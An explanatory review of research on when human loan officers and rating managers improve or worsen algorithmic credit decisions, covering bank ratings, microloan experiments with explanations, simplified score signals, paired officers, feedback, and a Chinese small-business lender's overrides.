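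The researchers' interpretation is still plausible, and it affects how a firm should judge its staff. Credit2B's model predicts whether a customer will pay on time, but a supplier also cares about what it earns on the sale. Suppose goods that cost $70 to produce sell for $100. The supplier gains $30 if the customer pays and loses $70 if the customer never does. By the break-even formula given earlier, it should sell to any customer who is more than 70% likely to pay. A bank that lends $100 for $10 in interest needs a borrower who is about 91% likely to repay.

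A customer with an 80% chance of paying is therefore worth $10 on average to the supplier, even though one in five such customers will default. If managers judged credit staff only by defaults, they would count each of these as a mistake, and staff would learn to turn away profitable customers. An employee who overrides the model to approve such a customer may accept its estimate of the risk and still think the sale is worth making.

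Judging staff by sales alone would be no better. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David found that when a bank paid loan officers by volume, the officers made 31% more loans and the default rate rose by 24%. A firm needs to weigh the profit on good accounts against the losses on bad ones. The results from Costello and colleagues suggest that staff accepted some risk to increase sales, but without data on profit margins, the researchers could not tell whether the added profit outweighed the added losses.

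### Managers who revise company ratings

When banks lend to companies, a scorecard often proposes a risk rating and a manager sets the final one. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied managers' revisions at a large US commercial bank whose clients were mostly on the West Coast. Their data covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 companies from 2010 to 2018, on a scale from 1, the safest, to 15.

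This bank judged its loan officers, who found new clients, by how many deals they made. It judged the separate managers who set the ratings by how much risk the bank took on. That gives the managers a reason to be cautious, and they did raise ratings more often than they lowered them. The totals from the study's comparison of the two ratings are as follows.

| Manager's decision | Ratings | Share |
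|---|---|---|
| Kept the scorecard's rating | 20,526 | 55% |
| Rated the company riskier | 10,576 | 28% |
| Rated the company safer | 6,347 | 17% |

Harding and Vasconcelos then tried to predict the managers' final ratings from the scorecard rating, the company's accounts, its industry, details of the loan and several grades the bank had given the company. One grade was for how the company's management had responded to past trouble. A company got a B, for instance, if it warned the bank in good time but did little to fix the problem.

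Their best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. It matched the manager's rating exactly in 95.9% of cases. Managers kept the scorecard's rating 55% of the time, so simply repeating that rating would have been right in more than half of cases. But the model made only 1,535 errors. Even if all of them were among the 16,923 ratings that managers changed, it predicted 91% of those correctly.

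That is remarkably high, and there is good reason to doubt it. The average company appears in the data more than eight times, and some appear over 50 times. The researchers tested their models by training on four-fifths of the ratings and predicting the remaining fifth, holding out each fifth in turn. They do not say that they kept all of a company's ratings in the same fifth. If they did not, the model could have learned from one rating that a company with certain assets in a certain industry got an 11, then been tested on a nearly identical record of the same company.

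The other results fit this explanation. A simpler model based on a weighted sum of the facts, which is bad at memorizing individual companies, matched only 53.7% of the ratings, slightly fewer than the bank would have matched by assuming that managers never changed anything. The random forest still matched about 85% when the researchers removed the scorecard rating and all the financial figures. But managers might instead weigh facts in complicated ways that only the random forest could capture. Testing the random forest on companies that weren't in its training data would show how much of its success came from memorization.

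### Differences between managers

Harding and Vasconcelos looked for managers whose decisions were unusually hard to predict among the bank's 328 rating managers, and found 14 at the 5% significance level. The model's average error for these managers was about 2.9 times the average for all managers. The paper's text gives this figure in "notches", or steps on the rating scale, but its table defines it as a ratio. The researchers conclude that a small number of managers caused most of the deviations from the model.

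Their numbers don't support this. In 328 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 16 significant results. At the stricter 1% level, the researchers found four, and chance would produce about three. Some of the 14 managers may have had unusual methods, but the test gives little reason to think so. It measures only whether the model could predict the managers' ratings, not whether any manager was harsher or more accurate than the others.

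When the researchers trained the random forest on each year separately, its agreement with managers also rose, from 91.2% of cases in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018. Managers may have come to defer more to the scorecard, or the bank may have improved the scorecard, leaving them less to correct. Harding and Vasconcelos say they can't tell which.

### What a predictable override is worth

Harding and Vasconcelos argue that an algorithm could do this particular task just as well, and that the bank might process loans faster and more cheaply without the managers. But they set aside whether the companies defaulted, so they could not say whether the managers' changes were right. Their findings therefore don't show that an override adds nothing if a model can predict it.

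Suppose a scorecard rates 100 restaurants at 9 and managers move all of them to 11. A model trained on these decisions will predict them perfectly, whether or not the managers were right. The managers have corrected a flaw in the scorecard if restaurants it rates 9 default as often as other companies rated 11, but they have added an error to every file if those restaurants default no more often than other companies rated 9.

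In the first case, the bank should build the correction into the scorecard so that managers no longer have to make it by hand. Their work was valuable until then because the bank learned of the flaw from them. The bank would also need a way to find new flaws, since a model that copies past revisions won't find them. In the second case, automating the managers' decisions would save the bank their salaries, but the model would keep making their mistake.

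Bank staff also supply some of the inputs, such as the grade for a management team's response to trouble, which they assign based on their own opinion. Removing the grades and other categories from the full model lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so they may have mattered little. But that figure is no more reliable than the 95.9%, since a model that recognizes companies from their accounts would gain little from the grades.

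Others in a bank may still distrust an opinion after it has been put into a score. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) studied a bank whose staff could add soft information at several points in its scoring process. Companies that applied at branches far from the office with final authority got less credit than companies with the same score at closer branches. The researchers take this as a sign that soft information still loses credibility as staff pass it through the bank.

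The overrides that the random forest failed to predict could be the most valuable ones, or they could equally be careless mistakes. The model missed 1,535 ratings and the bank recorded 359 defaults, so the missed ratings could include a warning about every company that went on to default, and the model would still score 95.9%. Among Liu's Chinese loan officers, the unpredicted part of each decision did help to forecast repayment.

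A bank that records its overrides, as supervisors generally expect, could run a fairly simple test of whether managers spot risk that the rating misses. In Harding and Vasconcelos's data, managers left 7,671 of the companies' ratings at 9 and downgraded 3,133 from 9 to 10 or 11. If the managers spotted extra risk, the downgraded companies should default more often. At a default rate of around 1%, the two groups would have about 77 and 31 defaults if the managers spotted none, but the downgraded group would have closer to 63 if its companies were twice as risky. A difference of that size should be visible, though a small one would not.

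The test would have its own problems. A worse rating can lead the bank to lend less or demand more security, which changes the chance of default. Harding and Vasconcelos also point out that banks often renegotiate loans to companies in difficulty, so many failures never appear as defaults. To find out whether its managers were right, a bank would have to count those renegotiations too.

### Two earlier findings about discretion

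Costello and colleagues call the earlier research mixed and cite two studies that seem to disagree. By their account, Degryse, Liberti, Mosk and Ongena (2013) found that loan officers' discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could. The same four researchers wrote the last chapter of Mosk's thesis, *Essays on banking*, which uses hand-collected internal bank records to study how banks monitor small firms with soft information.

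*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. Discretion was widespread at the banks it studied, especially for existing customers of middling credit quality. Officers used soft information mainly for customers with no credit history, such as young people, and otherwise relied mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line.

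The two findings can both be true of the same bank. Suppose a rule approves applicants who default 4% of the time and rejects 100 others, 10 of whom would default. Officers overrule it and lend to 50 of the rejected applicants, two of whom default. These loans have the same 4% default rate as the ones the rule approved, but the 50 applicants the officers left out would have defaulted 16% of the time. The officers' discretion therefore predicted default, even though their loans performed no differently from other loans.

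If the discretionary loans had instead gone to people with the same scores as everyone else, equal performance would suggest that the officers had added nothing to the score. What "no difference" means therefore depends on the comparison group. A study may also find no difference because it has too few defaults to detect one.

Steffen and colleagues' distinction between kinds of customer fits the slider experiment fairly well. The officers they studied turned to soft information when a customer's file was thin, and in Costello and colleagues' data, discretion reduced late payment most for the thinnest files. When customers had a credit history, officers mostly reinterpreted facts that a model could also use, which Liu's results suggest people do poorly.

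Loan officers can still judge poorly when a borrower's file is thin. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2019) examined a large US credit union, a lender owned by its members, whose loan officers had considerable authority and relied heavily on soft information. According to Costello and colleagues' summary, behavioural biases impaired the officers' reading of that information and lowered the quality of their loans.

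## Microloans: explanations and training as aids to better overrides

When staff use their discretion badly, a lender can take it away or try to help them use it better, either by showing them why the model made its recommendation or by training them to spot its mistakes. The best field evidence on explanations comes from microloans, small loans that lenders usually make without collateral. The evidence on training is much weaker.

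### Four ways of working with an algorithm

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Across four conditions, the evaluators saw either limited or rich information about each applicant, and the algorithm's reasons were either visible or hidden. According to a summary on Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, evaluators first decided on their own, then saw the algorithm's recommendation, then made a final decision.

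This order produces three decisions on the same application: the evaluator's own, the algorithm's and the final one. The comparison therefore isn't skewed by staff getting the hard cases and the model getting the easy ones. The final decisions were better than either the evaluators' or the algorithm's alone, on both approvals and denials. Ordinary loan files don't contain the outcomes needed to judge denials. The journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* adds that this improvement held in all four conditions. The judges in Dane County, who also saw a recommendation before deciding, showed no such improvement.

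Asking evaluators to decide before they saw the algorithm's recommendation may have mattered as much as anything the researchers varied. An evaluator who has already chosen "approve" will almost certainly notice when the algorithm recommends "reject". A bank officer who opens a file with the score already on it may never form her own view. Evaluators in every condition decided first, so the experiment can't show how much that step contributed.

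Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working with it when they had rich information and reduced that benefit when they had little. One possible explanation is that reasons drawn from a short file mostly repeat what the evaluator has just read, which makes the recommendation seem more convincing without giving her anything new to check. With a long file, she can at least use the reasons to decide where to look.

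Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that disclosing the algorithm's reasons did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. Without its reasons, evaluators override 30 wrong recommendations and 30 right ones, so the number of errors stays at 100. With its reasons, they override 45 wrong ones and 18 right ones. Total overrides rise only from 60 to 63, but errors fall to 73. Given the result for limited information, a lender with a dozen facts per applicant shouldn't expect this benefit.

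The same article opens by reporting that loan officers decided better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. Asked how the researchers had encouraged "structured disagreement", Lu said that they had varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals. A bank that just told its staff to be more sceptical would be doing something the experiment did not test, and might get more overrides without getting better ones.

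Lu also said that working together reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. That would help applicants, but whether it helps the lender depends on the size of any increase in bad approvals that the test could not detect. If a default costs $500 and a repaid loan earns $100, as in the earlier example, one extra default cancels the profit from five good applicants who would otherwise have been rejected.

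### Reasons that contradict each other

An evaluator who never disagrees with the algorithm only reproduces its decisions, so adding a person can help only when that person disagrees. Wang and colleagues found that what made evaluators disagree was different from what made their disagreements correct.

Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but the extra disagreement did not improve the results. That makes sense if the difference is only one of habit. An evaluator who gives income more weight than the algorithm does will override it whenever an applicant's income is low, whether or not the recommendation is wrong.

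*Self-contradiction*, where the algorithm's reasons appeared inconsistent, did help. For example, the algorithm might give two main reasons for rejecting a shopkeeper's application: the loan is large for her income, and she has repaid every previous loan on time. The second reason favors lending, so the evaluator has cause to look again. Such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm and more likely to be right when they did.

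Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases. Disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse, as expected with a model that is usually right.

The researchers randomly varied what evaluators saw, but not which applications had contradictory reasons. The algorithm may simply be less accurate on those applications. If it errs on 5% of applications with consistent reasons and 30% of those with contradictory ones, an evaluator who overrode it at random would be right six times as often in the contradictory cases. But 70% of her overrides in those cases would still be wrong, so they would make the results worse. The final decisions were better than the algorithm's, so the evaluators must have done more than identify the cases where it is less accurate.

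If contradictory reasons are a good warning, software can flag them so that a lender needn't rely on staff to notice them. Lu recommends highlighting such signals and setting rules for when staff may override, but the experiment tested neither. Staff who learned that a flag meant the model may be wrong might start overriding every flagged application.

### Rich information with explanations

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with a machine, and whether the machine provided explanations. They drew on the psychological distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and expected that a harder task and a reasoned example to react to would each encourage deliberate thinking.

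The W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* describes the information. The short version had 12 items commonly used in lending, such as income, home ownership and payment history at other microlenders. The long version added about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and location data showing how often the applicant visited cinemas, malls or hospitals. The article also gives these default rates:

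| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Staff, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Staff alone, long version | 10.6% |
| Machine alone, long version | 5.2% |
| Staff with the machine and its explanations, long version | 3.1% |

Most of the fall in defaults came from the machine. Adding people and explanations then cut the default rate by another 2.1 percentage points, or about 40% of the remaining defaults. Lu and Zhang found that people added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only the long version or only the explanations.

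A lower default rate doesn't prove that the lender was better off, because staff can lower it just by refusing more people. Suppose the machine approves 1,000 applicants, 52 of whom would default, and staff then turn down 200, including 27 of those 52. The default rate falls from 5.2% to 3.1%, but the lender loses 173 customers who would have repaid. If each default loses $500 and each repaid loan earns $100, the lender avoids $13,500 in losses but gives up $17,300 in profit. Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions, which suggests that the staff weren't just stricter.

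Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to active rethinking. An explanation drew evaluators' attention to an unfamiliar fact, which they connected with other facts already in the file, and those facts helped them correct the machine's mistake. In their summary for practitioners, Lu and Zhang conclude that machines should handle borderline cases and people should re-examine cases whose facts form no consistent pattern.

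This reverses the usual practice of sending borderline cases to staff. It also seems to conflict with the US car-loan experiment, where underwriters did worst on loans that were hard to predict. Those underwriters had neither a machine recommendation nor an explanation of one. If that accounts for the difference, people are poor at judging a confusing file from scratch but fairly good at finding faults in someone else's assessment of it. No experiment has yet compared the two tasks on the same loans.

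Explanations also narrowed a gender gap. According to the W. P. Carey School, the machine relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, and men play more than women. Lu said that explanations prompted evaluators to think again, which tended to reduce the machine's bias.

The evaluators' preferences may have helped narrow the gender gap. In another microlending study summarized on Lu's research page, Hu, Huang, Li and Lu found that human evaluators favoured female applicants, partly from preference and partly from mistaken beliefs about risk. If the machine had rated women lower, evaluators who also favoured women would have narrowed the gap without any rethinking. Their higher accuracy is some evidence against this, because the lender in the other study would have made more profit without the evaluators' bias.

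### One experiment or two

The two papers share two authors, a research grant and much of their design, so they might report the same experiment. *The Power of Disagreement* cites *1 + 1 > 2?* as separate work, but the citation doesn't show whether the data are separate.

Wang and colleagues found that people improved on the algorithm in all four conditions, whereas Lu and Zhang found an improvement only when people had both rich information and explanations. The results could differ because the first concerns correct approvals and denials, while the second concerns defaults. Wang and colleagues also required an independent decision, which could have helped evaluators in the other three conditions.

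Both papers support giving explanations to staff who have plenty of information. But their research teams overlap, and they may use data from the same lender, or even the same loan applications, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

More information will also help only as long as it distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. In a later trial described on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model. When that share was 15–30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults didn't change. At 60–75%, the applications read so much alike that evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions.

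### A simpler recommendation

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested giving staff less information about the model's score rather than adding an explanation. They recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, and paid them 10 cents for each correct decision. Some participants had no AI help, and some saw the model's score as a probability. The others learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on their group.

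Participants who saw a yes-or-no signal at 50% were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more often than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than the group with the exact score.

Withholding a model's exact estimate can improve a loan officer's decisions by giving the model more influence over borderline cases. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying. An officer who distrusts the model and dislikes the application might settle on 45% and reject it. If she is told only that the model's estimate is above 50%, she has to consider everyone in that group, whose average chance might be 80%. That could raise her own estimate to 55%, so she would approve the loan. An applicant at 95% would seem less likely to repay than the model predicts, but she would approve him either way.

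The right threshold was 50% because the bonus weighted both kinds of error equally. A lender that loses $500 on a default and earns $100 on a repaid loan would need a threshold of about 83%, the break-even chance calculated earlier.

In this experiment, the participants' own reading of the applications added no predictive power beyond the model's score, so the best they could do was follow the signal. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the group with exact scores and an ideal decision-maker, so even the participants with the best signal lost about 6 points by departing from it.

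That probably explains why simplicity helped here while detail helped the microloan evaluators. Reasons are useful to someone who can check them against other information. Wang and colleagues' evaluators with limited information had less to check them against, and showing them reasons did some harm. Before choosing between the two designs, a lender needs to know whether its staff can add anything to the score. It can test this by checking whether their independent judgments predict repayment among applicants with the same score.

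The benefit also varied a good deal from person to person. Men and women did equally well without AI, but men improved nearly four times as much with it, because they relied on it more. Staff with less experience in the industry started out worse and improved more. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that using past decisions to choose a threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points on average.

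Staff may not read explanations even when a lender provides them. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers saw an AI's prediction of default and could choose to see the reasons for it. Those whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the prediction but tended to avoid the reasons, which might have revealed that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers. In a further experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when they complemented the participants' own information and made their decisions more accurate. The participants were not bank staff; Chan recruited 2,512 people online, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. But many banking systems also require a click to see the reasons, and busy officers have their own motives for skipping it.

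### Trust among bank managers

Carter and Hersh (2022), in *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap*, studied explanations at a large bank. They built a dashboard that predicted whether the bank would finish paying out a loan behind schedule, and surveyed 685 analysts, managers and other staff before and after showing it to them. A randomly chosen group also saw measures of the model's performance and a *Shapley breakdown*, which shows how much each fact about a loan contributed to the prediction. If the average loan has a 30% chance of delay and a particular loan has a 55% chance, the breakdown might attribute 15 points of the difference to the size of the project and 10 to the country.

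Staff who saw the explanations rated the predictions as more useful but felt they understood them less. A bar chart of 20 contributing facts may have helped some people realize that the model was not simple, which would be a good sign, or it may have confused them. Senior managers and people unfamiliar with AI trusted the predictions least, and staff in general trusted them more for complex loans.

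Successive versions of this research make different claims. Harding and Vasconcelos cite a 2020 version as finding that most managers did not change their beliefs when they saw the algorithm's insights. A 2022 version, *Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide?*, reports that explanations made the reluctant groups five to seven times more likely to trust the predictions, although trust among all staff rose by only 4.5%. By December of that year, the claim had become "some evidence" that reluctant groups respond more strongly, and this more cautious version is the one to rely on.

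These findings don't show whether explanations improve overrides, because Carter and Hersh measured only trust. More trust helps only if the staff who gain it had been rejecting good predictions. The senior managers who trusted the model least may have known reasons for late payments that the model didn't account for.

### Guidelines for gathering information

Lenders can also use a risk score to guide how staff investigate an applicant, while leaving the decision to staff. *Out of Balance?* (2025) examines a lender to very small businesses whose guidelines recommended either a video call or a face-to-face meeting with the applicant, depending on the algorithm's risk score. Liu's results from China suggested a similar division of labour, in which the model assesses the information on file and staff gather what is missing.

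The data cover 20,734 applications, with closer analysis of 2,601. More experienced evaluators were less likely to use the recommended kind of meeting. They may have been overconfident, or they may have learned which applicants they could assess well enough by video call. They may also have received different applicants, since experience was not randomly assigned. It would be useful to compare repayment between similar applicants whom evaluators did and did not meet in the recommended way.

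### Two officers on one file

Another possible safeguard is to have loan officers work in pairs. Wan and Chandrasekhar, in *Joint Lending, not Borrowing*, tested this at Spandana Sphoorty, one of India's largest microfinance lenders. In six sessions, 114 officers ranked sets of 10 or 20 anonymized loan files, alone or in pairs. Some files came from successful loans, and others came from defaulted loans or blacklisted applicants. Officers earned money for each successful loan they ranked near the top.

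Some officers saw only a credit-bureau report, while others also saw the application, which included details such as the applicant's caste, religion and gender. The researchers call these details soft information, though caste recorded on a form is quite different from what an officer learns in conversation. Officers who worked alone were 19 percentage points less likely to assess a file correctly when they had the extra details. The researchers also report this as a 28% fall, which implies a drop from about 68% to 49%.

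Pairs did only slightly better than individuals on average. Among pairs who showed bias on a test of unconscious associations with caste, the extra details lowered accuracy by almost 24 points, so a colleague with the same prejudice apparently does little to correct it. The researchers write in their summary that pairing helped most when the two officers came from different castes.

The officers worked without an algorithm, so the study can't show whether having a partner makes someone more willing to question a recommendation or whether both people simply accept it. The study gives stronger support for keeping details that staff are likely to misuse off the screen, which is also cheaper.

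### Training and feedback

The most direct way to improve overrides would be to teach staff where their model makes errors, or to tell them how their past overrides turned out. No published trial appears to have tested either approach with bank staff. The closest evidence comes from instructions given to microloan evaluators and from studies of other jobs.

Lu's research page describes two field experiments in microlending, by Ware, Raghu, Shao and Lu, that come closer to the "encouragement" in the press account. In one, evaluators who were told that they were the primary authority in the decision processed information more deeply, used the recommendations more discerningly and felt more responsible. The summary reports only that decision quality did not fall, so the instruction seems to have changed how people worked more than how well they decided. The other experiment asked evaluators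 to imagine the borrower's perspective and consider the borrower's circumstances, which improved accuracy. These papers are under review at journals and have not yet been published.

Dreyfuss and Hoong review research on teaching people to avoid biases and conclude that most of it finds little effect unless the training is very extensive, such as a course in statistics. What people do learn tends not to carry over to other subjects. This matters less for a lender, which only needs its staff to get better at one task with one model.

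Telling people which facts a model uses may help more than teaching them about bias. The special issue's editors describe experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand for products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to take the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Someone who always gives her own forecast 40% of the weight relies on it too little when she has such information and too much when she has none. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced this error. A loan officer could use the same kind of list to check whether the model already includes the severance payment or lost customer that is prompting her to override it.

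Feedback on people's own performance can also change how much they rely on a model. In an online hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, managers were overconfident about their ability to choose workers. After they learned how well they had chosen, the share willing to delegate to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. This kind of feedback reduces unnecessary overrides, but it doesn't teach people which recommendations to reject.

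The apparent source of the feedback may matter. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, tested AI-generated performance feedback on a company's employees. The feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that it came from AI lowered it, though less so among longer-serving employees. A bank that sent its loan officers automated reports on their overrides could get the same reaction, especially from new staff.

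A lender could easily mislead its staff by basing feedback only on its own records, which show whether approved borrowers defaulted but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose an officer makes 20 low-side overrides (approving people below the cut-off) and 20 high-side overrides (rejecting people above it) in a year. Six of the people she approved default, while 15 of the people she rejected would have repaid. If she learns only from the records, she will see the six bad approvals but not the 15 mistaken rejections, so she will approve fewer people below the cut-off and go on rejecting people above it.

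To correct this, the lender could grant loans to a small random sample of the applicants whom staff want to reject against the model's advice. This would cost far less than lending to everyone, because the model has already rated these applicants as acceptable risks. After about one loan term, staff would have feedback on both kinds of override.

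## Small-business loans in China: when loan officers add to or subtract from the model

At a lender in Zhejiang, a province in eastern China, loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the lender's records to study which overrides are worth keeping. They calculated how much the officers' changes had added to or subtracted from the profit on each loan, then looked for what the better changes had in common.

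### Why the lender brought loan officers back

The company opened in December 2015 and lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired a new group of loan officers, who saw the model's recommendation and made the final decision.

It did this partly because of a cap on interest rates. A lender can lend to risky borrowers if the interest covers the expected losses. If 15% of a group will repay nothing, for example, the lender has to charge the whole group about 17.6% to get its money back. The cap limited how far the model could raise rates, and the model rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. In slides for a later version of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add that the company hoped to reach customers for whom soft information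 might matter more.

Regulators have since announced a new cap on what micro-loan companies can charge. Caixin's *China Caps Borrowing Costs Charged by Micro-Loan Companies* (2026) reports a cap of 24% a year including all fees, falling to about 12% by the end of 2027. The legal publisher Chambers says the later limit is four times the loan prime rate, a Chinese benchmark. The Zhejiang lender charged an average of 14.5% on its loans in 2024, so if the new rules cover it, it will soon have even less room to charge higher rates on riskier loans.

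Customers apply through the company's app or website or at a branch, with help from a customer officer, who brings in business and collects the paperwork. The model then uses more than 20,000 variables, including central-bank credit records and the applicant's spending, to recommend approval or rejection. It also proposes a credit limit, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it recommends rejecting. A loan officer reads the report, holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, and sets the final terms. Customers draw on the credit when they need it, on average four times.

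### What the officers changed

The analysis covers 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024.

| Average | Model's terms | Officers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

The model had recommended rejecting 61% of these borrowers, so most of the loans were low-side overrides. The officers also gave at least a quarter of the borrowers five times the model's credit limit or more, and cut the limit by 10% or more for another quarter. They charged lower interest rates to borrowers the model had rejected than to those it had approved, although lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more.

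Chen and colleagues left out about 6,800 loans from 2024 because the customers still had repayments to make. The officers set an average loan term of about two years, so the missing loans probably include many of the longest ones, on which the officers departed furthest from the model.

### Whether the officers raised profit

Profit here means the present value of what the borrower paid minus the amount lent. In the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues put average profit at 13,153 yuan per loan under the officers' terms and 12,109 under the model's. The officers' changes raised profit on 57% of the loans and lowered it on about 43%.

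The officers' profit figure comes from actual payments, but the model's is an estimate, because nobody lent on the model's terms. The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. In the December 2025 version, Chen and colleagues put profit under the model's terms at 13,377 yuan, 223 yuan *more* than the officers earned. The officers' figure was the same in both versions, and its difference from the model's was statistically significant in each.

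The two versions differ in the interest rate they assume for borrowers the model had rejected. The earlier version used the rate the model had proposed for them, which was often very high. The later version assumed that the lender would have rejected them and lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate. This change lowered the average rate used for the model in the comparison from 18.2% to 16.4%, so the estimated effect of human intervention changed from a loss to a gain.

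The later assumption is more realistic about rates, since many borrowers would refuse a very expensive loan. But it favours the officers, because it combines other customers' interest rate with the rejected borrower's own repayment record, and customers whom the model approved would presumably have repaid more reliably.

The officers look much better if we assume that the company had money it could not otherwise lend. That may have been the case, since it brought officers back because the model was rejecting too many applicants. The unlent money would then have earned almost nothing, so the officers deserve credit for all the profit on loans the model would have rejected.

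Much of the officers' extra profit came from lending more. Their profit was about 9% higher than on the model's terms, but their credit limits were about 27% larger, so they earned 8.1 yuan per 100 yuan of credit approved, compared with a calculated 9.5 yuan on the model's terms. Lending more can still be worthwhile for a company with spare funds.

The comparison also assumes that a customer with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much. In the paper's worked example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed 100,000, and the lender made a profit of 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that the customer would have borrowed only 50,000 under the model's limit, for a profit of 3,491, so the officer seems to have added 2,442 yuan.

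But the customer could have borrowed the full 100,000 yuan under the model's limit. In that case, the lender would have made about 6,982 yuan at the model's higher rate, and the officer's changes would have cost it about 1,049 yuan.

### Whether the same borrowers would have defaulted

The calculation uses the same repayment record for each borrower under the officer's terms and the model's. Liu, who also studied how Chinese loan officers read their files, called this the "most troubling" assumption in a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. If a borrower defaults because the officer lent too much, the calculation also counts a default on the model's smaller loan, which hides part of the officer's mistake.

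In a hypothetical example, the model recommends lending ten borrowers 100,000 yuan each, and an officer lends them 200,000 each. A repaid loan earns 10% of the sum lent, and a default loses 30%. Two borrowers default on the larger loans, so the officer's lending earns 8 × 20,000 − 2 × 60,000 = 40,000 yuan. If the same two would have defaulted on the smaller loans, the model's terms would have earned 20,000 yuan, and the officer has gained the lender 20,000. But if one of the two would have repaid the smaller loan, the model's terms would have earned 9 × 10,000 − 30,000 = 60,000 yuan. The officer has then cost the lender 20,000 yuan, though a calculation that assumes both would have defaulted either way still shows a gain of 20,000.

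Larger loans can cause defaults. In *Gradual Optimization Against Heterogeneous Moral Hazard*, Li, Ma and Wang (2023) studied about 94,000 loans from a Chinese online lender that charged every borrower the same rate for a 14-day loan. They used day-to-day changes in the lender's average loan size to separate the effect of loan size from borrowers' own preferences. An extra 1,000 yuan, which nearly doubled the average loan, increased both late payments and loans that were never repaid. These were consumer loans, though, and the size of the effect may be very different for business loans more than a hundred times as large.

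The assumption could also understate the officers' performance, because they lengthened terms and lowered rates as well as lending more. A borrower who took the officers' average loan in full and repaid it in equal instalments would owe about 7,600 yuan a month. The model's average loan, though smaller, would require about 8,700 yuan a month. Some customers who kept up with the officers' loans might therefore have defaulted on the model's. The calculation probably overstates the officers' performance most where they increased loans the most.

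As a check, Chen and colleagues looked only at the 15,513 loans that were not in default, where they consider the assumption safer. The conditions that had made officers' decisions better or worse mostly had similar effects in this group. But the check leaves out any loans that officers may have caused to default by lending too much, so it can't show how many there were.

The data also omit every application that the officers rejected. If the model recommended rejection too, the omission doesn't affect the average, since the lender would have earned nothing either way. But the omitted applications also include high-side overrides, in which officers rejected applicants the model would have approved, and some of these may have lost the lender good customers. Liu asked how many there were and suggested that the omission would be a small concern if they made up less than 5%, but a serious one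 at 20–30%.

A randomized trial would avoid some of these invented outcomes. Su et al. (2025) registered one, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, that randomly assigns which loan officers may use an AI assistant and is due to end on September 30, 2026. It should show how an assistant changes officers' decisions, but not how the model would perform alone.

### What the better and worse decisions had in common

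The average depends heavily on assumptions, so comparing loans with one another may be more informative. Chen and colleagues expressed the officers' contribution to each loan as a percentage of the amount lent and tested which conditions raised or lowered it.

The researchers found signs of soft information in the comments officers wrote when approving a loan. They recorded whether a comment was in the longest quarter, and whether it discussed the business's prospects, mentioned support from relatives or explained something that looked bad in the file. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Another noted that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. The researchers also recorded whether an existing client or an acquaintance had referred the borrower.

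To capture conflicts of interest, the researchers recorded whether the loan officer and the borrower came from the same province, which they call a hometown tie. They also identified loan officers under pressure to catch up, meaning those who had approved fewer loans so far that day than their colleagues had averaged by the same time of day in the previous week. A large screen in the officers' meeting room showed everybody's progress. To measure weak monitoring, the researchers recorded whether the customer officer worked in a remote area, because loan officers have to assess how reliable customer officers are, which is harder at a distance.

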